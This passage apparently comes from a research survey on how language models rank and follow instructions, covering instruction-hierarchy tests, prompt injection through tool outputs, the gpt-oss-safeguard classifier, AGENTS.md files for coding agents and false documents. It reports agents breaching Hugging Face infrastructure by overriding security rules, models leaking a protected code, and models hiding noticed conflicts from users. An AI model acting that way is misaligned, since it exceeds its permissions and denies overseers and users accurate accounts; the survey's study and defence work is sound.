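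A high score on conflicts with users doesn't guarantee a high score on conflicts with tool outputs, or the reverse. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction in the tool scenarios but scored 93.1% against users. Scores also varied with the kind of rule. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. They refused to leak information to an injected instruction 80.3% of the time. When a tool's output contained an instruction to change the format of their reply, they kept the original format only 49.8% of the time, so testing only for leaks would overstate how well a model follows its rules.

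McCauley and colleagues also measured how much an operator can improve compliance by wording the rule more firmly. A detailed warning about instructions in tool outputs raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

It is also unclear whether models respond to the role at all, since system and user messages differ in position and wording as well as label. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors by keeping the text fixed and changing how it reached the model. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When one message contained two conflicting lines, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When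 a policy placed first, in the system message, conflicted with later messages, every Qwen model usually followed the later message, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained on the hierarchy, usually followed the policy.

For tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file location, Laddha and colleagues also sent the operator's policy as a labelled user message. In every model they tested, even gpt-oss, the policy prevailed more often there than in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss). The ranking is meant to have the opposite effect.

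At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. An operator who has read the ranking in OpenAI's published rules may therefore still be unable to tell from an ordinary-looking answer that the model has set the operator's policy aside.

### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

Conflicts also arise without an attacker. A document may contain an editor's note, such as "(revise this paragraph)", that has nothing to do with the user's request. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) put three such notes into each test document and asked models to translate, polish or otherwise process the text. To pass, a model had to do the task, keep the format and act on none of the notes.

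Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 models fell from 66% for the smallest (0.6 billion weights) to 38% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look harder for the intention behind a text and so mistake stray notes for requests. Further training with reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5%.

The decline may be due more to how Alibaba trained Qwen3 than to model size. The leading proprietary models generally did better, though none was fully robust. The largest Qwen3 model also did very badly in IH-Benchmark, with 5.4% compliance against tool outputs. Reasoning helped the three Qwen3 models that activate only part of their network for each token, including the largest, but hurt the small and medium-sized conventional ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will separate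 instructions from data more reliably.

### Where in the process a model fails

A wrong reply doesn't show why the model failed, so Kariyappa and Suh used the written reasoning that some models produce before answering to sort failures into three kinds. The model may miss the relevant instruction, notice it but misjudge which instruction takes precedence, or decide correctly and then break the rule anyway. They placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system rule and a user message that contradicted it.

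When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke a system rule about the form of the reply, and no other turns separated the rule from the conflicting instruction, it had usually misjudged which of the two took precedence. In longer conversations, it increasingly missed the system's rule altogether. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the safety tests, by contrast, it usually reasoned correctly but then did not comply. In one case, a system message defined a secret access code and said that the reply must not contain it. When the user asked for a description of the system's instructions, the model noted in its reasoning that it must leave out the code, but then included it in the reply.

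These diagnoses assume that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Kariyappa and Suh call this reasoning evidence but not an infallible record.

Their simplest experiment doesn't need that assumption. The system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. With one exchange in between, the model stayed in English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. Yet the model could recognise the conflict. When asked separately whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right.

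One possible remedy for that gap is to have the model check its own draft and rewrite it if it breaks a higher-ranked rule. This cut failures on rules about the form of the reply by 81% to 99% across three models, but made the median wait 48% longer. A check that examines the input while the model is already writing made the wait 17% longer.

### A tendency, and how it wears down

Attacks that adapt to these models succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest. The better of Kariyappa and Suh's two checks reduced GPT-5.3's failures by 86% against fixed attacks, but by only 45% against attacks that a second model revised after each reply. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5-Mini-R. The attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily, but checking the model's output slowed the increase. Chen and colleagues did not test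 adaptive attacks, so their gains could also be smaller against them.

The formula describes a rule without exceptions, but the model has learned only a tendency to follow it, as with any written rule. The strength of that tendency varies with the length of the conversation, the position of the text and the persistence of the opponent. For an operator whose model can only produce text, 94% may be good enough, but an agent that can move money or delete files also needs limits in the surrounding software.

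Models' failures to rank instructions correctly have already had consequences outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, because they believed it might hold information useful for their tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

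## gpt-oss-safeguard: a safety classifier that reads its policy when it runs

Software can't check a rule that needs judgement on its own, but it can use a second model to judge. A safety classifier is a model that labels a piece of text, such as a user's message or a chatbot's draft reply, as breaking a policy or not. The software then blocks whatever the classifier flags. The software enforces the block, but the decision depends on the classifier's output, which may be wrong.

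Developers traditionally train safety classifiers on thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe, adjusting the weights until the classifier reproduces the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. The classifier can be accurate, fast and cheap to run, but the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes.

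In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that receive the policy as text together with the content to judge, so a developer can change a rule by editing the text. The larger model has 117 billion weights and the smaller one 21 billion, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI fine-tuned both from its general-purpose gpt-oss models, following the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it had trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of the compute for safety reasoning.

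### A policy, a post and a verdict

Suppose the library from the earlier examples runs an online noticeboard and doesn't want it to become a marketplace. Its staff might write this policy:

- N1: A post violates the policy if it offers goods or services for payment.
- N2: Members may give or lend things without payment.
- Definition: "Payment" means money or goods that the poster requires in return.
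- Output: Give 1 for a violation or 0 for none, the deciding rule, and one sentence of explanation.

The policy goes into the system message and the post into the user message. A member writes, "Free piano, you collect. A few pounds towards the last tuning would be nice." The model first produces its reasoning: the post mentions money, so N1 might apply, but the definition covers only money the poster requires, and "would be nice" is not a requirement. The verdict follows in a separate channel: 0, N2, "The poster suggests a contribution but does not require one." The noticeboard's software needs only the verdict, but a moderator can also read the reasoning.

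If the staff change "requires" to "requires or suggests", the same post should get a 1 under N1. A classifier trained on labelled posts would need new labels and more training to make that change.

The wording of the policy therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including borderline examples and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually". In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best, though the models can handle about 10,000. Writing such rules is hard even for experienced teams, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduced ready-made policies on six kinds of risk to teenagers.

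### Scores on OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports results on one internal test and two public datasets. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. Results on the public datasets are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags). All figures are percentages.

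| Model | Right on every policy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score is based on a severe measure, which requires exact agreement on every policy and counts being right on nine out of ten as wrong. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would be right on all ten about 46% of the time (0.926¹⁰). Under the same assumptions, gpt-5-thinking's score corresponds to 91.9% per policy and the base model's to 89.4%, so a gap of almost 14 points in the table could come from about three points per policy.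 OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, and real errors tend to cluster. The measure also doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms.

The extra training helped, since both safeguard models beat their base models on all three tests. The lead over gpt-5-thinking was small, and gpt-5-thinking was ahead on ToxicChat. In *SafePro* (2026), a test on professional tasks for agents, the smaller safeguard model with a custom policy beat the fixed-policy classifier Qwen3Guard by a large margin, but general models prompted to act as judges were much more accurate than either.

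### Labels, speed and hostile posts

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests developers consider training one for complex risks. Reading the policy at run time is most useful when a risk is new, the rules change often, or labels are scarce.

The reasoning is also slow. OpenAI's own systems use small, fast classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should examine, and sometimes run Safety Reasoner in the background so users don't have to wait. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took about 8 seconds per item with low reasoning effort, 22 with medium and 63 with high. Llama Guard 3, a fixed-policy classifier, took 0.8 seconds. More reasoning did not improve accuracy. Average F1 over six test sets was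 90.5% at low effort, 90.0% at medium and 82.0% at high.

Their own classifier decides for each rule whether to write out its reasoning. It took 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.6 seconds when reasoning about every rule, and its F1 was no lower.

The policy and the content arrive in different roles, so the classifier also depends on the instruction ranking that OpenAI trains into its models. OpenAI tested this by forbidding a certain phrase in the developer message and having the user message try to trick the model into producing it. The larger safeguard model resisted 78.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for its base model, and the smaller one resisted 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for its base model. The models were much better at protecting a password, succeeding at least 92% of the time in every case. The safeguard models tended to do worse than their base models on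 these tests, and OpenAI hasn't found out why.

OpenAI considers this less important than it would be in a chatbot, because users aren't meant to talk to the classifier. But the text of a noticeboard post becomes the user message, so whoever writes the post can address the classifier in it. The tests measured how often the model produced forbidden phrases or leaked secrets, not how often a hostile post could change the label the classifier gives it.

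### Deleting the rule that the text violates

If a classifier follows the policy text, removing a rule should remove its effect. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* (latent policy guardrails) with items that violated at least one rule in a supplied list. They deleted only the violated rules, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained specifically to apply user-written rules, did so in only 36%.

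DynaGuard did respond to the policy to some extent. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, all three models labelled nearly everything safe. Plausibly, the presence of rules makes the classifier check for violations, but its training largely determines what it counts as one. Li and colleagues also think DynaGuard relies on a rule's position in the list. When they shuffled the rules, which should make no difference, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%.

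The policy therefore has only partial control over such a classifier, in the sense used throughout this reference. If the library's staff decided to allow sales and deleted N1, the classifier might keep blocking them, and nobody could tell why from reading the policy. Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss this, because when the policy forbids what the classifier would have flagged anyway, a correct verdict doesn't show whether the policy was responsible. DynaGuard-8B, for example, had the highest accuracy of the four models in the shuffling test as long as the rules stayed in their original order.

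The exact percentages need some caution because a remaining rule may overlap with the deleted one, in which case "unsafe" could still be right. Li and colleagues also don't say whether the percentages cover all the unsafe items or only those a model had originally flagged. This matters for Qwen3-4B, which had missed many unsafe items. They did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B, so gpt-oss-safeguard might do better than DynaGuard, but that is a guess.

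### Long policies and unfamiliar rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies average 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules. The hardest policies express such rules through invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates. Results are again given as percentages.

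| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

The increase from 2.0% to 42.3% shows that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most rules but has trouble combining them. In the one-at-a-time version, Zhang and colleagues gave it each rule with the relevant context already organised. An operator could do the same, but a 29-rule policy would then need 29 verdicts per item from a classifier that is already slow.

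Splitting up the policy helps much less with invented concepts. Like the removal test, this suggests that these models do best when a policy resembles what they learned in training. The hardest policies are also longer, though, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause of the drop.

Even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched keywords instead of applying the rule. For example, it treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim that the chatbot had denied or had only attributed to someone else.

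### Teaching classifiers to depend on the text

Several newer classifiers try to fix this in training. For *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 9 billion weights on policies that contradict one another, so that it could get the labels right only by reading the policy supplied. The model gives a verdict in under 200 milliseconds. Ant Group observed that a model doesn't necessarily adapt to a new policy in its prompt. For *SingGuard* (2026), which also handles images, it edited rules, for example by adding an exemption, and recomputed the correct label for the same content each time. SingGuard's accuracy under changed rules was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for a general model of similar design. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly tests image classifiers on cases where changing only the policy should turn a pass into a block.

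*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to Capital One's system of the same name, applies the method to agents' actions. It varies either the policy or the actions while keeping the other fixed. The largest AdaGuard model named exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases on the paper's own test set, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. On DynaBench, a set of user-written rules from another team, GPT-5.2 did better, by 82.9% to 70.7%. So at least part of what the classifier learned seems specific to the data built for the paper.

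Li and colleagues built a classifier that must name the violated rule whenever it flags something. It scored 72.2% on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%, so making a classifier name a rule evidently doesn't ensure that its verdict depends on that rule.

*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a system in which a logic program, rather than the model, applies the rules. The system translates the policy into this program in advance. For each item, it works out which of the program's conditions hold, and the program derives the verdict. Deleting a rule from the program is therefore certain to remove its effect. The system can still misjudge whether a condition holds, and someone has to revise the program whenever the policy changes. For one set of experiments, the developers wrote the programs by hand with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them manually.

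### Whether the stated reasons follow the policy

OpenAI presents the visible reasoning as a way for developers to understand the classifier's decisions, but warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that isn't in the policy. The noticeboard's classifier might, for example, cite a ban on bulky items that the staff never wrote.

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the reasons apply the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasons. A classifier may fail the second check by describing a serious risk and then answering "safe", or by finding nothing wrong and answering "unsafe". Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that passed both checks, and also aligned the internal activity behind the reasons with that behind the verdict. For their larger model, the consistency score on prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39,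 apparently out of ten, and average F1 rose from 69.9% to 81.6%. These classifiers used one fixed policy rather than policies written by users.

Another training method that Wang and colleagues tried gave an even higher consistency score, 9.65, but a lower F1, 80.7%, so reasons can fit the verdict well even when the verdict is wrong. Model judges assign the consistency scores by reading the text, and a consistent text may still leave out what caused the decision. This is a real possibility here because the model that wrote the reasons for the training examples had already been given the correct verdict.

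*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports such omissions in general models making decisions about risk. Changing how a report was framed flipped between half and four-fifths of selected decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned the framing. By contrast, when a probability increased, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

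An operator can test whether a cited rule mattered by deleting it and running the same item again, as Li and colleagues did. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule covers the item, the cited rule does not explain the verdict.

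## AGENTS.md: instruction files for coding agents

Programmers steer coding agents much as a moderator steers gpt-oss-safeguard, by editing a text that the model reads. A coding agent reads and edits a project's code and runs commands, such as the project's tests. The code sits in a repository, and many repositories now include a file called AGENTS.md that tells agents how to work there. If the library from the earlier examples had a repository for its online catalogue, the file might contain these lines:

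- Install packages with uv, not pip.
- While you work, run only the tests for the part you changed. The full test suite takes 20 minutes.
- Never edit the files in the "generated" folder. Change the schema and rebuild them.

When a session starts, the software around the model copies the file into the context. The format's website, AGENTS.md, requires no particular headings or fields. A large repository can have more files in its subfolders. According to the website, the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's own requests override every file. In practice, agents differ in how they find and combine the files, as Kearns (2026) notes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. Because the agent loads the file automatically, the file must come from someone the user trusts.

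Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, reads a similar file called CLAUDE.md and has also supported AGENTS.md since September 2026. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The median repository's instructions were 818 words long. Most repositories had rules about code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow. But 74.0% of the directives came without a reason, so an agent has little basis for deciding how to apply them in cases their author didn't foresee.

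### Success and cost

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, ran the main experiment on whether these files help. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, they gave four coding agents real programming tasks and ran tests on the resulting code. They took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set drawn from 11 popular Python projects without such files, and built another 138 from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had added one. Each agent attempted every task once with no file and once with a file that a model had generated using the agent's recommended set-up command. Each agent also attempted the 138 new tasks once more with the developers' file. The table gives the percentage of those 138 tasks that each agent solved.

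| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files did not significantly affect success on these tasks (p = 0.37) or on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). Here, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files had no effect. The files significantly raised the cost of running the agents, by 23% on these tasks and 20% on SWE-bench Lite.

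The developers' files added 2.4 points compared with no file (p = 0.21) and raised cost by about 19%. They outperformed the generated files by 4.2 points (p = 0.038). That p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for them. A sample of this size could also miss a real gain of two or three points.

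The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are more likely to depend on it, which may explain some of the gap. But when the same tasks were run with and without a file, the agents used such tools more with the file, and they also ran more tests and searched more of the code.

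Gloaguen and colleagues also tested removing the section on testing from the generated files. GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in its success rate. The section therefore changed how the agent worked without making it better at the tasks. Extra tests add cost without improving the success rate if the agent would have solved the task anyway or can't solve it at all.

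Many files also repeat what the agent can find for itself. Overviews of the repository did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. (They left Claude Code out of this test to save money.)

Success here means only that the code passed the tests, so a file that keeps agents from editing generated code may be worth having even if it doesn't help them pass more tests. The evidence on running time and token use is also mixed. Kearns cites a study by Lulla and colleagues of 124 tasks, in which agents with a file had a 28.64% lower median running time and produced 16.58% fewer output tokens.

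In a smaller experiment with newer models from July 2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, for 288 scored runs in all. The agents received no file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with topic pages, while Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The differences were not significant for either agent, but the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect.

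Khatri reports that in the runs that came closest to passing, the agents made errors of design or detail that knowing more about the repository would not have prevented. In one task, an agent built a complete compiler optimisation but introduced a bug.

One file, which contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did change how Claude Code worked. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a page it could consult. Its working time fell by about 24%. Codex's working time did not change. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in five tasks from one repository.

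### Skills: packaged procedures

An AGENTS.md file describes one project, whereas an agent skill is a reusable document about one kind of work, such as writing tests in a particular framework. A skill typically contains steps, conventions and code templates, and the agent loads it when a task needs it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public directory listed more than 1.55 million skills in September 2026.

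Han and colleagues tested 98 public skills. They wrote ten tasks that each skill should help with, and ran each task with and without the skill under four combinations of agent and model. Over the 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. With 98 tests at the 0.05 threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so the smaller of these six effects are weak evidence of a real difference.

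The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill for Viper, a configuration library for the Go programming language. This gain is more convincing because the agents' actions explain it. All 40 runs with the skill used the library the tasks expected, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. In the other 20, the agents wrote their own configuration code, which often failed the checks.

A skill can also override an explicit instruction in the task. In one case, the task required Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, to put four workflow files in a folder called "ci". The skill's template for this kind of file specified a different folder in its first line. Without the skill, the agent followed the task and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the template's folder, and 14 checks failed because the files weren't in "ci".

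More than one skill caused this kind of interference. In 118 pairs, adding a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more, and in 39 of those the required file was missing or in the wrong place. Han and colleagues recommend short operational guidance over templates with fixed paths and values.

They also conclude that a skill's value depends on the agent and model, partly because 40 of the 98 effects changed sign between Codex and Claude Code running the same model. But effects close to zero would often change sign by chance. A skill for the testing tool Vitest is better evidence. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the necessary software in four of ten tasks without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other agent-model combinations already installed it almost every time without the skill and got no consistent benefit from it.

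### File size, position and contradictions

Advice on writing these files often concerns their layout. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested several layout choices in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The comment appeared in 67.7% of functions with a typical version of the file and in none of 524 functions without it. Although the agent omitted this trivial comment about a third of the time, the difference is very strong evidence that the file influences what the agent does.

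None of the layout choices made a detectable difference:

- **Size:** compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500.
- **Position:** it was 67.7% with the instruction at the top of a 250-line file and 61.8% with it at the bottom.
- **Structure:** it was 67.7% with one file, 68.2% with two and 61.7% with four.
- **Contradiction:** it was 63.7% without a conflicting instruction and 64.1% when a second file forbade comments inside functions.

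The statistics positively favour "no effect" for size and contradiction. For position and structure, they rule out only effects larger than about six points.

The task mattered more, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that complied 70% of the time would comply about 57% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and McMillan looked for the decline only after seeing the data.

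### The number of rules

McMillan's longer files added text around a single target rule, but obeying many rules at once is harder. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models in July 2026 to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules set things like the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rules.

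| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Some decline is inevitable, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably under 80 rules as it did under ten, and errors were independent, about 60% of its essays under 80 rules would have been perfect (0.938⁸). None were, so its reliability on individual rules must have fallen too.

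Zarzycki's counts average about 57 statements per repository, of which about 30 are rules. Perfect scores in Eliav's results became much less common in that range. A coding agent's task is easier than this suggests, because few of a project's rules apply to any one change.

Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, it raised the share obeyed by 6.6 points for Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Repeating the rules may help more. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier test in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average.

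Rules can also interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 rules at random from a pool of 22. Models obeyed about 96% of rules when given one at a time. With twenty rules, the share fell to 60% for Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. However, the pool contains 15 pairs of rules that cannot both be obeyed, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and a random set of twenty includes about 12 of these pairs. No model could have scored 100% on such a set, so the figures overstate the effect of the number of rules alone. They are still a fair warning about long files to which many people have added rules without checking the existing ones.

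### Rules that agents ignore

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used scripts to check 6,541 commits (saved changes) by agents in 268 repositories from real projects against the instructions in force at the time. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or essentially never. The study did not compare these results with the same work done without the file, so agents may have done some of what the instructions asked anyway.

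Whether agents follow a rule may depend partly on what it requires. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects' policies about AI-written code. On their own, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, which helps explain why they failed to follow it. When the prompt quoted a disclosure rule, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its use of AI in 77% of cases. But when the quoted rule required the agent to refuse the work, three of the four agents never refused, and Codex with GPT-5.5 refused only 10% of the time.

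An agent can also follow an outdated file too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed a stale instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Projects can use software to check some rules instead of relying on the agent to read and follow them. ContextCov, a tool that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also covers, turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Kearns likewise advises projects to move a rule into a formatter or an automatic check wherever one can enforce it reliably.

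## Documents that contradict the model: what it follows and what it discloses

A coding agent can check an outdated AGENTS.md file against the code, but a model answering a factual question from a document may have only its own parametric knowledge to check it against. Researchers call a disagreement between the document and that knowledge a knowledge conflict. Either can be wrong, because the document may contain an error or the world may have changed since the model was trained.

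### What five models did with false documents

In November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues at the company Faculty AI tested five models on false documents about things the models knew (*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*). The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers started from exam questions in health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document.

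For each question, one language model picked the most believable wrong answer and another wrote a confident case for it. The researchers then had this text rewritten in three styles: a three-sentence LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia-style article with references, and a formal research paper. One question is about a young man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right step is to drain the fluid pressing on his heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs. The encyclopedia-style version also explains away his normal breath sounds, which are evidence against this treatment.

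In the simpler of two experiments, the models read the encyclopedia-style article, answered the multiple-choice question and gave a short justification. They usually chose the article's wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the right answer more often than the other models. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also tested the models on two older collections of conflicts. The models mostly resisted the false claims in FaithEval, which are more openly absurd, but not those in the other collection.

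Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. The psychology articles misled the models most often and were flagged least often.

Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict, from flagged adoption, in which it mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. Silent adoption was the main failure. Flagged adoption, most visible in Gemini and Qwen, still produces a wrong answer but gives the user a reason to check it. All five models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they flagged the conflict. A model that is more confident in its answer may be more likely both to flag the conflict and to keep its answer, so this doesn't show that flagging itself helps.

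A model can also notice the conflict and leave it out of the reply. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts substantially more often in their written reasoning than in the justification meant for the user, while Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned them far more often in the justification. Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict, but they sorted the answers by what the justification contained. In some of those cases, the model had probably noted the conflict in its reasoning. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so their users would not know that the model had noticed a conflict.

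### False documents in realistic tasks

In the second experiment, which was closer to ordinary office work, the user pasted in a document and asked for help with a task. A low-stakes task might be to expand personal study notes on chest trauma, and a high-stakes one to update an emergency department's protocol. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply did the task, flagged the conflict and corrected the false claim.

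GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did the task. Only these two models were less willing to do the high-stakes version. The other three were about as willing to work on a hospital protocol as on study notes.

The document's plausibility affected disclosure much more than the stakes did. The five models rated each encyclopedia-style document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already established). The share of replies that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. Human readers would probably show a similar pattern, but it means that models least often flag the errors a user is least likely to catch. Because the tested models did the rating, the scale partly measures how well each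 document had fooled them.

Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so it is unknown how much an instruction to report contradictions would help. Such an instruction might also produce false alarms, since the models occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer.

### A direction that switches the answer

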